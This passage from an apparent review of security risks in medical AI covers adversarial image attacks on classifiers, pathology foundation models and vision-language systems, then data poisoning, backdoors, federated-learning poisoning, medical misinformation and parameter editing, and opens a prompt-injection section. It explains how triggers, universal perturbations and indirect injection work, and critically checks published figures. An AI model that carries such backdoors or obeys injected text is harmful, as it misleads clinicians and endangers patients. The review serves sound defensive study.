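| Both random start, same design, different patients | 0.86 → 0.56 | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.87 → 0.67 |
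| Both random start, different design, half as many different patients | 0.86 → 0.80 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.87 → 0.71 |

For eye images, the same attack method could completely reverse the target model's ranking or barely affect it, depending on what the target and the attacker's copy had in common. Pre-training both models on ImageNet made attacks transfer much more easily for eye and chest images. For lymph node slides, it made transfer harder and did not improve the models' ordinary accuracy. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that where pre-training helps, both models keep more of what they learned from ImageNet.

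Finlayson and colleagues' black-box figures come from a setup close to the top row of the table, since their target and substitute models shared a design, ImageNet training and a public dataset. An attacker facing a model built on private data should expect to do worse, perhaps much worse.

Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of high-stakes systems keep design details secret and avoid standard parts where they can do so without losing much accuracy. That condition excludes many cases. When they trained eye-image models on a tenth of the data, as a small company might, the pre-trained version's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 under an attack developed on a model of the same design. The version that started from random weights fell only from 0.61 to 0.60, but a model that ranks patients so poorly is of little use even when no one attacks it. Few hospitals would accept many more everyday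 errors to prevent an attack that may never happen.

They also disagreed with an earlier claim that medical models are easier to attack than others. That claim came from white-box tests, in which tiny changes are enough. In their own black-box tests, the changes became visible before the attack reached full strength. They chose *ε* = 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1% of the full range, as the largest change that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image, though even that was faintly visible on X-rays.

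### Transformers, and the models that followed

The networks discussed so far are all convolutional, which means they build up a picture from small neighbouring regions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares every patch with every other. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) asked whether this design is harder to fool. They trained both kinds of network to sort kidney cancers into three types using slides from 897 patients, then tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. Without an attack, the two performed almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 for the convolutional network and 0.958 for the transformer.

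Under a white-box PGD attack at *ε* = 0.0015, the convolutional network's score fell to 0.429, while the transformer's fell only to 0.827. On the harder task of classifying stomach cancers, the convolutional network's score fell from 0.782 to 0.000 at the same *ε*. The researchers concluded that pathology should move to transformers for their "inherent protection".

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' own figures give reasons for doubt. On the usual scales for pixel values, a change of 0.0015 is less than half of one step in an image with 256 levels per colour. Saving the attacked slide in that format would round the change away, so an attacker could use it only by feeding unrounded pixel values directly into the model. The transformer's advantage had nearly gone at *ε* = 0.1, where PGD succeeded on 64% of image tiles against the convolutional network and 61% against the transformer. In the blinded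 test, observers began to notice the changes only at 0.19 for the convolutional network and 0.13 for the transformer, although the researchers set the 0.1 result aside as close to what people can see.

Pathology has moved to transformers. Its leading systems are now foundation models, large networks that developers train once on huge collections of slides and then reuse for many tasks. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven of these models, all transformers, with a single fixed pattern of faint noise. They optimised the pattern on one model, UNI2-h, to make the model's internal description of an altered image as different as possible from its description of the original. They then added the same pattern to new images without further calculation.

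On nine types of bowel tissue, the pattern cut UNI2-h's accuracy from about 97% to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also worked on models that were not used to make it. Virchow2 fell from 97.23% to 25.52%, and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. Two older convolutional models also failed badly. FGSM, a one-step attack run for comparison, left UNI2-h at 67.2%, so testing with FGSM alone would have made these models look much safer than they are.

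Wang and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images than the 2022 study did, up to *ε* = 20, or nearly 8% of the usual 0–255 range. Their results therefore don't contradict the finding that transformers resist very small changes, but they show that choosing a transformer is not enough to protect a model against larger ones.

A universal pattern is easier to use than the earlier attacks. A change that the team computed for particular tissue images cut accuracy on those images to 0% but left it at 95% on new ones, so an attacker would have to compute a new change for every patient. With a universal pattern, an attacker who could add one line of arithmetic to a slide scanner's software could alter every image it produced.

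The harm was smaller in a test closer to diagnosis, which used whole slides, as pathologists do, rather than single small tiles. Wang and colleagues tested SlideChat, a research assistant that answers questions about whole slides. They made a new pattern using the assistant's own image encoder and added it to every tile. Overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, so the tile results alone would have exaggerated the damage. But accuracy in predicting whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, which is serious because the result guides treatment.

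### Systems that combine images and language

Newer clinical tools often accept an image and a written question together. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked such vision-language models by changing only the background of a scan and leaving the diseased area untouched. They wrote a plausible wrong diagnosis on a blank image, then adjusted ten background squares in the scan until four public image encoders produced similar internal descriptions for the two images. They also added a term to the calculation that pushed the models' attention away from the diseased area. No pixel value could change by more than 16/255, about 6% of the full range.

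The researchers tested the attack on six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general commercial systems that newer ones have since overtaken. A language model graded the answers, giving high marks when the diagnosis changed but still suited the type of scan. The attack scored 0.74 out of 1 against the open model Qwen2.5-VL and 0.48 against Gemini. With a quarter of the budget, the scores fell to 0.43 and 0.33. A score of 0.48 does not mean that 48% of patients would be misdiagnosed, because the scores are the grading model's marks. Models of this kind also misread unaltered scans, so part of each score may not be due to the attack.

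Some medical assistants look up similar cases or documents before they answer, and an attacker can target this step. *Medusa* (2025) describes an altered image that makes the system retrieve the wrong material, so that the language model bases its report on misleading evidence. When transferred to a retriever based on BiomedCLIP, a public medical encoder, the attack succeeded 66% of the time at *ε* = 8/255, compared with 27% for an earlier method. Larger perturbation budgets raised the attack's success rate only slightly.

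### Redrawing the X-ray

All these attacks except the patch keep every pixel close to its original value. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, the kind of generator behind many text-to-image tools. A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise under the guidance of a written prompt. The attack adds noise to a compressed version of a real X-ray and has the generator rebuild the image, using a prompt that contains one invented word. It adjusts how the software represents the prompt to steer the rebuilt image towards one that the diagnostic model gets wrong. No fixed *ε* limits the change, but the picture stays plausible because the generator has learned what X-rays look like.

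In a test for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack cut a DenseNet classifier's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.389 and a ResNet's from 0.756 to 0.565. Pal and colleagues report that the attack outperformed FGSM, PGD and another established attack on every model they tried.

That comparison is weak. Bortsova and colleagues describe a standard check for such experiments, which is that a many-step attack with full access to the model should do better than a single-step one. Here PGD, the many-step attack, did worse than single-step FGSM against two of the three atelectasis models, and it left the ResNet at 0.745, close to its starting score. Finlayson and colleagues had driven the scores of similar networks to zero. The older attacks were probably badly tuned, so the new one may not be stronger. The researchers also did not compare their attacked images with X-rays that the generator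 had rebuilt without an attack. Rebuilding alone can blur fine detail, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

Their check with a clinician is more informative. The diagnosis stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered atelectasis images but for only 73.8% when the attack targeted several diseases at once. In the remaining quarter of the multi-disease images, the generator may have added or removed signs of disease, so a model that changes its answer is not necessarily wrong. Images altered in this way are closer to forged scans than to adversarial examples. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their clinical assessment is preliminary and that they have not yet tested whether the attack transfers.

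### Can ordinary scanner noise do the same?

Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, argue that small image changes could make a diagnostic model fail even without an attacker. They trained a DenseNet-121 to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs, then attacked it with a one-step gradient method on 150 X-rays. At *ε* = 0.021, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0%. In their view, scanner calibration, image compression and transmission faults cause changes of similar size, so clinical systems "may already be operating in their adversarial danger zone".

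The attack result is credible, although the sample is small. The inference drawn from it does not follow, because the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. In the linear example above, random noise would have to be nearly 400 times larger than the coordinated change to have the same effect, which is more than any image format can represent.

Gabriel and Yusuf did not test random noise, but others have. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the values of each adversarial change among the pixels, which keeps the size of the change the same but destroys its pattern. At *ε* = 0.02, the one-step attack reduced the AUROC for eye images from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version left it at 0.85. For chest X-rays, the attack reduced it from 0.75 to 0.55, and the shuffled version left it at 0.75. Wang and colleagues found that random noise at their much larger budget had a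 negligible effect on all seven foundation models. The X-rays in Gabriel and Yusuf's test also came from real scanners, with whatever faults those have, and the model still classified 89.3% of them correctly.

However, ordinary faults are not completely random. For example, poor calibration can brighten a whole image. In the linear example, adding 0.02 to every value would barely change the score if the positive and negative weights balanced, but would shift it by up to 3.01 if all the weights had the same sign. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and finding out where requires testing them with realistic faults.

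*CoDA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It altered brain, chest and abdominal scans with uneven shading, different display settings, resizing and compression, all of which occur in normal hospital work. BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 64.0% to 24.5%. The accuracy of Rad-CLIP, a better model for this task, fell from 85.5% to 28.0%.

For each image, the researchers searched for the combination of settings that hurt the model most, so these figures do not measure the effect of routine processing either. On abdominal scans, Rad-CLIP was right 50.0% of the time before the images were altered, which is chance level for a task with two answers, and 30.0% of the time after the search. Even a model that is only guessing can score below chance if someone tries many versions of each image and keeps the worst. To measure the effect of routine processing,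 Chen and colleagues would have had to apply each setting as often as hospitals do.

Gabriel and Yusuf may still be right that clinics should worry about poor images, as one of their results suggests. When they slightly blurred the attacked X-rays to try to remove the attack, accuracy dropped further, to 34.7%. If the same blur reduced accuracy as much on unattacked X-rays, the model would be unsafe in any clinic where images are sometimes slightly blurred. That would be a failure of ordinary validation, and the remedy would be to test on more varied images.

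### From the experiment to the insurer's model

The dermatologist already has the photographs on the practice's computer, so access is not the main obstacle. A stranger would first have to find a way to alter images in a hospital archive.

A bigger obstacle is that the dermatologist does not have the insurer's model. The white-box accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't apply, and the starting point is the black-box accuracy of 37.9% for skin, which means the model misclassified about 62% of altered photographs. The earlier calculation of the fraudster's gain assumed that 80% of altered photographs would earn a payment. At 62%, the expected gain per claim falls from $600 to $420, and it would fall further if the insurer's model had a different design or private training data. The dermatologist could improve an attack by submitting many versions, as Chen and colleagues did, but each attempt would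 appear as a claim in the insurer's records.

Public foundation models could give attackers back their advantage. If an insurer's supplier built its product on one, the attacker could download most of the system. Wang and colleagues made their pattern from UNI2-h's internal descriptions alone, so hiding the classifier that turned those descriptions into a diagnosis would not have protected the system.

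The budget depends on who will look at the image. An attacker must keep the changes small if a pathologist will study the slide closely, but an automated claims system with no human reader might accept a visible patch. The experiments used budgets from less than one step on the 256-level scale to 30% of the full range, the largest that Gabriel and Yusuf tried. Success rates usually rise with the budget, so a rate quoted without its budget is little help in judging risk.

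These experiments targeted research models, public foundation models and general-purpose assistants, not authorised medical devices in hospital use. Wang and colleagues write that even FDA-regulated products can be compromised. That is a reasonable suspicion, but their evidence comes from models that anyone can download. In a working system, the altered image would also have to survive the resizing, compression and checks between the scanner and the model.

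Wang and colleagues needed only 900 images and about 13 minutes to produce their pattern. A company with full access to its own product could run that test as a first step, and then stronger ones, before selling it.

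## Corrupting the training data: experiments with poisoning and backdoors

Unlike the attacks on images described so far, data poisoning changes the model itself, perhaps years before the patient it harms is scanned. How easy the poisoning is to notice depends on the attacker's goal.

The crudest poisoning attacks lower a model's overall accuracy. If someone swaps the labels on a tenth of the X-rays in a training set, the model will probably make more mistakes across all patients, and an ordinary validation study should detect this. A more careful attacker adds a specific false claim to the data, for example that a safe vaccine causes some disease. The model is then wrong about that subject but as accurate as before on others. A backdoor is even harder to find because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never see anything wrong.

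### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a simple model scores X-rays for pneumonia using two features. The first, *d*, is 1 if the image shows signs of pneumonia and 0 otherwise. The second, *t*, is 1 if the image contains a small black square and 0 otherwise.

score = −2 + 4*d* + *vt*

A sick patient scores 2, which the logistic function converts to an 88% probability of disease, and a healthy patient scores −2, or 12%. The weight *v* starts at 0 because no ordinary X-ray contains the square.

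The attacker now adds X-rays of sick patients that contain the square and are labelled "healthy". Training could reduce the loss on these images by shrinking the weight of 4, but the model would then miss pneumonia in thousands of clean X-rays. Making *v* negative also reduces the loss, and it leaves predictions on clean X-rays unchanged because *t* is 0 for all of them. If *v* reaches −6, a sick patient whose X-ray contains the square scores −4, and the predicted chance of pneumonia is below 2%.

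Testing on clean images cannot reveal the backdoor, because their *t* is 0 and the score is the same whatever the value of *v*. Real networks don't keep a separate weight for the trigger, and they separate clean from triggered behavior less perfectly, but experiments come close. A backdoor can even improve test results if the attacker poisoned the collection before the developers split it into training and test sets. Some test images will then carry the trigger and the attacker's labels, and the scoring will count the wrong diagnosis as right.

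*BadNets* (2017) is an early demonstration of backdoors in networks that classify handwritten digits and US street signs. A sticker made the sign network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The backdoor persisted when the researchers retrained the network for another task, and the trigger cut accuracy on that task by 25% on average. Medical models built on ImageNet networks could inherit a backdoor in the same way.

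### Backdoors in medical images

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, planted a backdoor using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They added a few black pixels to 40% of the training images and relabelled those images as showing only one disease, the target. They then trained a DenseNet-121 network normally. An attack succeeded if the model reported the target disease, with at least 90% confidence, in an image that contained the added pixels but came from a patient without the disease.

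| Trigger | AUROC on clean images | AUROC on triggered images, against the true diagnosis | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.846 | 0.848 | 26.8% |
| 1 pixel | 0.824 | 0.824 | 100% |
| 3 × 3 pixels | 0.851 | 0.704 | 99.8% |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 0.850 | 0.727 | 99.7% |

The backdoored models did about as well on clean images as the control, so a buyer who checked only that would have accepted them.

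The success rates overstate how reliable the attacks are, because each is the highest value at any point during training, and the attacker in this threat model can't control when training stops. At its lowest, the 3 × 3 trigger worked 67.4% of the time. The control, which had no backdoor, peaked at 26.8% because of false positives. The single-pixel trigger peaked at 100%, but at another point in training it had no visible effect on how well the model ranked patients.

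The poisoning rate is a bigger limitation. In a collection of this size, 40% of the training images must be tens of thousands of X-rays, and few insiders could alter that many. Nwadike and colleagues did not look for the lowest rate that would work.

When 0.1% of the test images carried the backdoor trigger, the model's overall AUROC stayed at about 0.85, but it fell to 0.76 when 10% did. A hospital that tracked overall accuracy would therefore miss an attacker who used the backdoor only occasionally.

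A doctor might still catch the attack with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The colour lay over the lungs on clean X-rays, but on those with the trigger it moved towards the breastbone, where the black pixels were. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try a trigger placed where disease would plausibly appear.

*FIBA* (2021) describes a trigger spread over the whole image. An image can be broken down into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). FIBA changes the amplitudes but leaves the phases alone, which avoids disturbing the anatomy because phase carries most of what makes shapes recognisable. The attack worked in three kinds of medical image analysis, and it can also target models that label every pixel, such as those that outline a tumour. In the paper's tests, it resisted several defences better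 than earlier attacks did. A heat map seems unlikely to help much against it, since the trigger has no single location to highlight.

Both attacks need access to the training data and later to the patient's image, where the attacker inserts the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could avoid the second step by choosing a trigger that patients already carry, such as signs of their demographic group. They cite a study in which models recognised patients' race from scans. The study shows that a model could pick up such a signal, but it did not involve planting a backdoor.

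### Hospitals that train a model together

Hospitals can train a joint model without sharing their patients' records, using a method called federated learning. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each one trains it on its own patients and returns only the changes to the parameters, which the server averages:

*w*′ = *w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₖ*) / *K*

Here *w* is the current set of parameters, *w*′ is the next set, *K* is the number of hospitals, and Δ₁ to Δ*ₖ* are the changes they send back. The cycle then repeats, usually many times.

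Federated learning protects patients' privacy but also prevents anyone outside a hospital from checking its images for poisoning. A dishonest hospital can poison its own data and then follow the rules, or ignore its data and send the server whatever model change it likes. Averaging across 50 hospitals reduces its influence to a fiftieth, but the hospital can compensate by multiplying its change by 50. If the server rejects changes that are too large, the attacker has to make smaller ones over many rounds.

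Abtahi and colleagues conclude that federated learning increases the risk from poisoning, because a careful attacker can keep its changes within the range of honest ones. They name the European Health Data Space, which is meant to connect health data on about 450 million people in 27 countries, as a case where this would matter. Their reasoning is sound within its limits, but the study they cite does not support their figure. Their summary table states that 250 poisoned samples at one dishonest participant gave a success rate of at least 60% in "federated LLM fine-tuning", and cites Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. That experiment trained single models on one pooled collection of public datasets, not across separate participants such as hospitals.

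### Planting medical misinformation

Language models learn from so much text that nobody can check it all. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training collection. Their supplement explains that they first classed each part of the collection as stable or vulnerable, depending on whether a stranger could add to it. They classed research abstracts from PubMed, which the US National Library of Medicine manages, as stable, and web crawls and open forums as vulnerable. Most of the medical terms they searched for were in PubMed material, but a significant share were in the web crawl.

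To poison the training data, the team used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to generate 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens (words or parts of words) each. The model's safeguards did not prevent this, and the articles cost less than $100 in total to generate. The team then trained its own models from scratch. Seven had 1.3 billion parameters and were each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One of the seven was a baseline trained on clean data. For the other six, false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, with a much smaller share of false articles.

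To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as the name of a medicine followed by "risks", and let it continue. People then judged hundreds of these passages for harm. The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful passages was 0.001% of the training tokens. Quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers put this at one million tokens out of 100 billion, or 2,000 articles about vaccines that cost $5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%.

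That last figure is ambiguous. If 20% of a clean model's passages were harmful, a rise of 4.8% could put the poisoned model's share at 24.8% or about 21%. Either way, the effect is modest, and the poisoned model was not wrong about vaccines every time, but it needed no trigger to produce harmful text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later review, refers to "adversarial prompts", but the prompts were ordinary openings that any patient might type.

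The simulation also did not test whether false articles could get into a web crawl and survive the cleaning that developers apply to crawled text, because the training software inserted them directly. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior author Eric Oermann works, says an attacker might get false articles into a crawl by hiding them in the invisible code of web pages when crawlers are due. It also mistakenly states that the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. Nobody outside the companies that developed those models could have retrained them in this way, and the poisoned models were the team's own.

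### Why the medical exams missed it

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests. They used two general language benchmarks and five sets of medical questions, including 1,273 questions from MedQA, which draws on medical licensing exams.

Poisoning that affects one subject may barely change a model's overall score. If ten of the 1,273 questions concerned the poisoned subject and the model went from getting all of them right to all of them wrong, its score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. Models this small also tend to score not far above chance on medical exams, so their scores have little room to fall. A stronger model might have shown a clearer drop on the relevant questions, but someone would still have to score those questions separately to see it.

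### A filter with many false alarms

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a language model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts stored as short statements. The graph links 21,706 concepts through 416,302 statements, which other researchers had extracted automatically from PubMed. GPT-4 first breaks a passage into claims of the form "drug, may treat, disease". The filter then finds the closest concepts and relationship in the graph, and flags the claim as potentially harmful if the graph doesn't contain that combination. A separate step handles negative claims, because the early version confused the claim that aspirin does not treat a certain kind of stroke with its opposite.

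According to the paper's abstract, the filter "captures 91.9% of harmful content". According to the supplement, 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, and it classified 78.1% of all passages correctly.

Those three numbers are enough to work out a fourth, which is how often the filter flags a safe passage. They fit together only if about 71% of the test passages were harmful. For 1,000 passages, that gives:

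| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (about 715) | 657 | 58 |
| Safe (about 285) | 161 | 124 |

The filter flagged 161 of 285 safe passages, or about 56%. These false alarms have little effect on the headline figures in a test where most passages are harmful, but they would make the filter hard to use in a clinic. If 5% of a model's passages were harmful and the filter performed the same way, it would catch 46 of the 50 harmful passages in every 1,000 but also flag about 536 safe ones, so only 8% of its warnings would be correct.

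The false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, so a fuller graph should reduce them. The filter flags a true statement that is missing from the graph just as it flags a false one, and medicine has many more than 416,302 true statements. The team also tried telling the poisoned model to be careful, giving it PubMed abstracts to draw on, and training it further on sound medical answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful output, but the researchers warn that the result might be different for models trained to follow instructions, the kind hospitals use.

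### Editing the parameters directly

Someone with the model file can insert false information into the model without any training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this by changing about 1.1% of a model's parameters.

Their method treats one layer of the network as a kind of lookup table. The layer is a grid of numbers, *W*. A phrase such as "the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen" reaches it as a list of numbers *k*, and the layer turns this into another list, *Wk*, from which the rest of the network produces "4,000 mg". The attacker works out which list, *v*\*, would produce the false answer, then changes *W* so that *k* leads to *v*\*. The simplest version of such an edit is

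*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*\*. Multiplying it by the list for an unrelated phrase gives almost the same result as before, provided the two lists have little in common.

Researchers edited a language model to insert 1,025 false biomedical statements. After each edit, the model became more likely to complete a sentence with the false answer and less likely to give the correct one, even when the sentence was reworded. Its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text, did not change. In another test, they edited Llama-3 using 1,048 false statements connected to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and 36.0% of its answers changed. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes the unedited model made, so the share of answers that became wrong may be lower.

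The team found its edits more precise than fine-tuning on the same false statements. But an attacker who edits a model has to get a hospital to install the altered file, whereas poisoning only requires publishing something that a developer will later collect. Hospitals may well install such a file, because many want to run models on their own computers for privacy and so download public ones that other groups have already adapted. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, researchers tend to share trained models because training is so expensive. Whoever shares a model could also have fine-tuned it for harm, an attack examined in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. Checking the original training data would not reveal either the edits or the harmful fine-tuning.

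### Is a fixed number of samples enough?

Attackers may not need to poison a certain percentage of a dataset, so a large dataset may not give the protection people used to assume. The strongest evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models learned from proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

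Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase, and then gibberish. Training on 100 of these documents did not create a backdoor in models of any size. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, a more than 20-fold difference that had little effect on the result. The team found the same pattern when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack.

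The pneumonia example suggests why. Clean images never contain the square, so they never push *v* back towards 0, however many there are. Whether the model learns the backdoor therefore depends on how many times the trigger appears during training.

The same reasoning suggests that the finding may not extend to false beliefs. Clean text about vaccines contradicts false text about vaccines, so more clean text should help counteract the false text. Alber and colleagues set their doses as percentages, so their experiments don't settle whether it does.

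Souly and colleagues caution that producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour and that a subtle one might need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made the model switch to German. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, such as a medical chatbot.

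Abtahi and colleagues apply the fixed number to medicine much more confidently. They say that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor in a clinical system, whatever the size of the dataset. They support this with a table that has a row for each type of clinical AI, and they do describe the studies as laboratory work. But the sources cited in the rows are less directly about medicine than the labels suggest.

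Wan and colleagues, whom the table cites for clinical documentation, trained T5 models to judge whether text was positive or toxic, and used "James Bond" as the trigger. They used 20 to 400 poisoned examples, and misclassification came close to 100%. The training set for this test held only about 5,000 examples, so 100 poisoned examples made up 2% of it.

For clinical decision support, the table cites *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). Rando and Tramèr attacked a training method in which people compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns their preferences, and the language model is then trained to score well on the reward model. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to corrupt the reward model. Getting the backdoor into the language model itself generally required poisoning about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, though fewer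 were enough with longer training or a single harmful topic. The 100 to 250 samples in the table therefore correspond to corrupting the reward model, which is the easier half of the attack.

| Type of system in the table | Poisoned samples | Success rate | What the cited source tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for documentation and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60–80% | Sentiment and toxicity (Wan and colleagues) |
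| Language model for decision support | 100–250 | 60–75% | Refusal of harmful requests (Rando and Tramèr) |
| Convolutional network for radiology and pathology | 100–500 | 70–95% | Digits and street signs (*BadNets*) |
| Vision transformer for medical images | 200–400 | 65–85% | Other networks, in a paper from 2018 |
| Federated language model | 250 | 60% or more | Sentiment and toxicity, without federation (Wan and colleagues) |
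| Scheduling agent | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated environments |

The vision transformer row cannot be right as it stands, because researchers introduced vision transformers in 2020, two years after the paper it cites.

The claim could still be true. A chest X-ray network learns from gradients just as a language model does, and a rare, distinctive trigger may well need only a few hundred examples. But in the medical imaging experiment with a known poisoning rate, Nwadike and colleagues poisoned 40% of the training images, far more than 250 in a million. Somebody could test lower rates with fairly modest resources by repeating their experiment with fewer poisoned images and larger datasets.

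### Clean data can switch a backdoor on

Adding clean training data may make a poisoning attack more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that did almost nothing on their own but created a backdoor when mixed with clean ones.

In their main experiment, they told a language model to always answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pass on habits through such data to another model that started out identical to it. The researchers trained a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction, and trained another fresh copy on the combined set. This copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never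 when it didn't.

In a similar experiment with an image classifier, researchers put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The trained network read patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time. It made the same mistake with only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, which had not been poisoned in training. When the training data also included 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. The clean data had taught the network to associate "7" with the patch rather than the shape of the digit.

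Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. In the poisoned data the task and the trigger always occur together, so training cannot tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour, and it tends to settle on the task. Clean examples of the same task rule that out. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists changing the model. With the values the researchers chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *q* = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to 0.76.

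The formula also bears on the fixed-number claim. As clean data grows without limit, the last term vanishes and *L* approaches 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share. With the same constants, the limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.14 for 250. The number an attacker needs therefore depends on the task and is not always 250.

Experiments have produced conflicting results when the poisoned data is extremely diluted. In Clarke and colleagues' work, the backdoor weakened again once a training batch contained, on average, less than one poisoned example. Souly and colleagues' largest model still learned the trigger from one poisoned document per billion tokens, far less than one per batch. The results may differ because Clarke's group fine-tuned small existing models, while Souly's group trained models from scratch.

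Clarke and colleagues have not tested large models or medical ones. If the effect holds for those models, the natural precaution of testing new data separately could miss a backdoor. A company that receives X-rays from a new hospital might train a trial model on them, find nothing wrong, and add them to its main collection. The clean X-rays from other hospitals could then supply the contrast the backdoor needs, with some mark peculiar to the new hospital's scanner as the trigger.

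### Looking for 250 images in a million

The company might prefer to look at the images. Suppose that an insider has placed 250 poisoned images in a collection of a million, as in one of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, and a reviewer checks a random sample of *n*. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned image is

1 − (1 − 0.00025)ⁿ

For 1,000 images this is about 22%. To reach 95%, the reviewer has to check about 12,000 images, which takes 33 hours at ten seconds each.

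That is affordable for a company whose product will read scans for years. But the calculation only covers whether the sample contains a poisoned image, and the reviewer must still recognise it. A black square on an X-ray is easy to spot, though it may pass for a scanner fault. A FIBA-style change leaves the anatomy intact, and a wrong label on a borderline scan looks like an honest disagreement. If the reviewer recognises one poisoned image in ten, the sample has to grow to about 120,000 images.

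The company can check far fewer images if it already suspects one hospital. If 50 hospitals each supplied 20,000 images, a sample of about 240 from the suspected hospital gives the same 95% chance of including a poisoned image. Checking all 50 hospitals to that standard brings the total back to 12,000. In federated learning, the company cannot check any of the images because they stay at the hospitals, where the only people able to review the poisoned ones may be the people who added them.

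## Misleading medical language models: simulated prompt attacks

An attacker who cannot change a model's training data may still be able to write something the model will read, which is called prompt injection. Researchers have tried it on medical conversations, cancer images, surgical videos and simulated hospital records, and it has often worked. How relevant these attacks are to a hospital depends on where the researchers put the text, because any patient can write in some of those places, while others are open only to someone who already controls a computer.

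### Why instructions and data get mixed up

A hospital database can keep commands and data apart. When a clerk searches for a surname, well-written software sends the search command and the surname separately, so nothing typed in the surname box can run as a command. A language model has no second channel. The application joins the developer's instructions *s*, the user's question *q* and any record or document *r* into one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates

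P( answer | *s*, *q*, *r* ),

the probability of each possible answer given all of that text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions more weight than anything in a document. But the markers are only more tokens, and the preference is a habit learned from examples, which usually holds and sometimes fails.

Clinical text makes the problem harder because the record should change the model's answer, as when a note about a penicillin allergy changes a prescription. Discharge letters are full of genuine instructions from one doctor to another, such as to stop a drug or repeat a blood test in two weeks. A model that ignored all these instructions would be useless, and a careful attacker will write instructions that look just like them.

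In direct injection, the attacker's text arrives in the user's own message, either because the user is the attacker or because someone has tampered with the message in transit. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as a referral letter, a clinical note, a scan or a web page. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection as influence by text whose source has no authority to direct the system. The attacker need not be present when the model reads the text. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) points out that ordinary database tampering can have the same effect, because the altered record ends up in the prompt.

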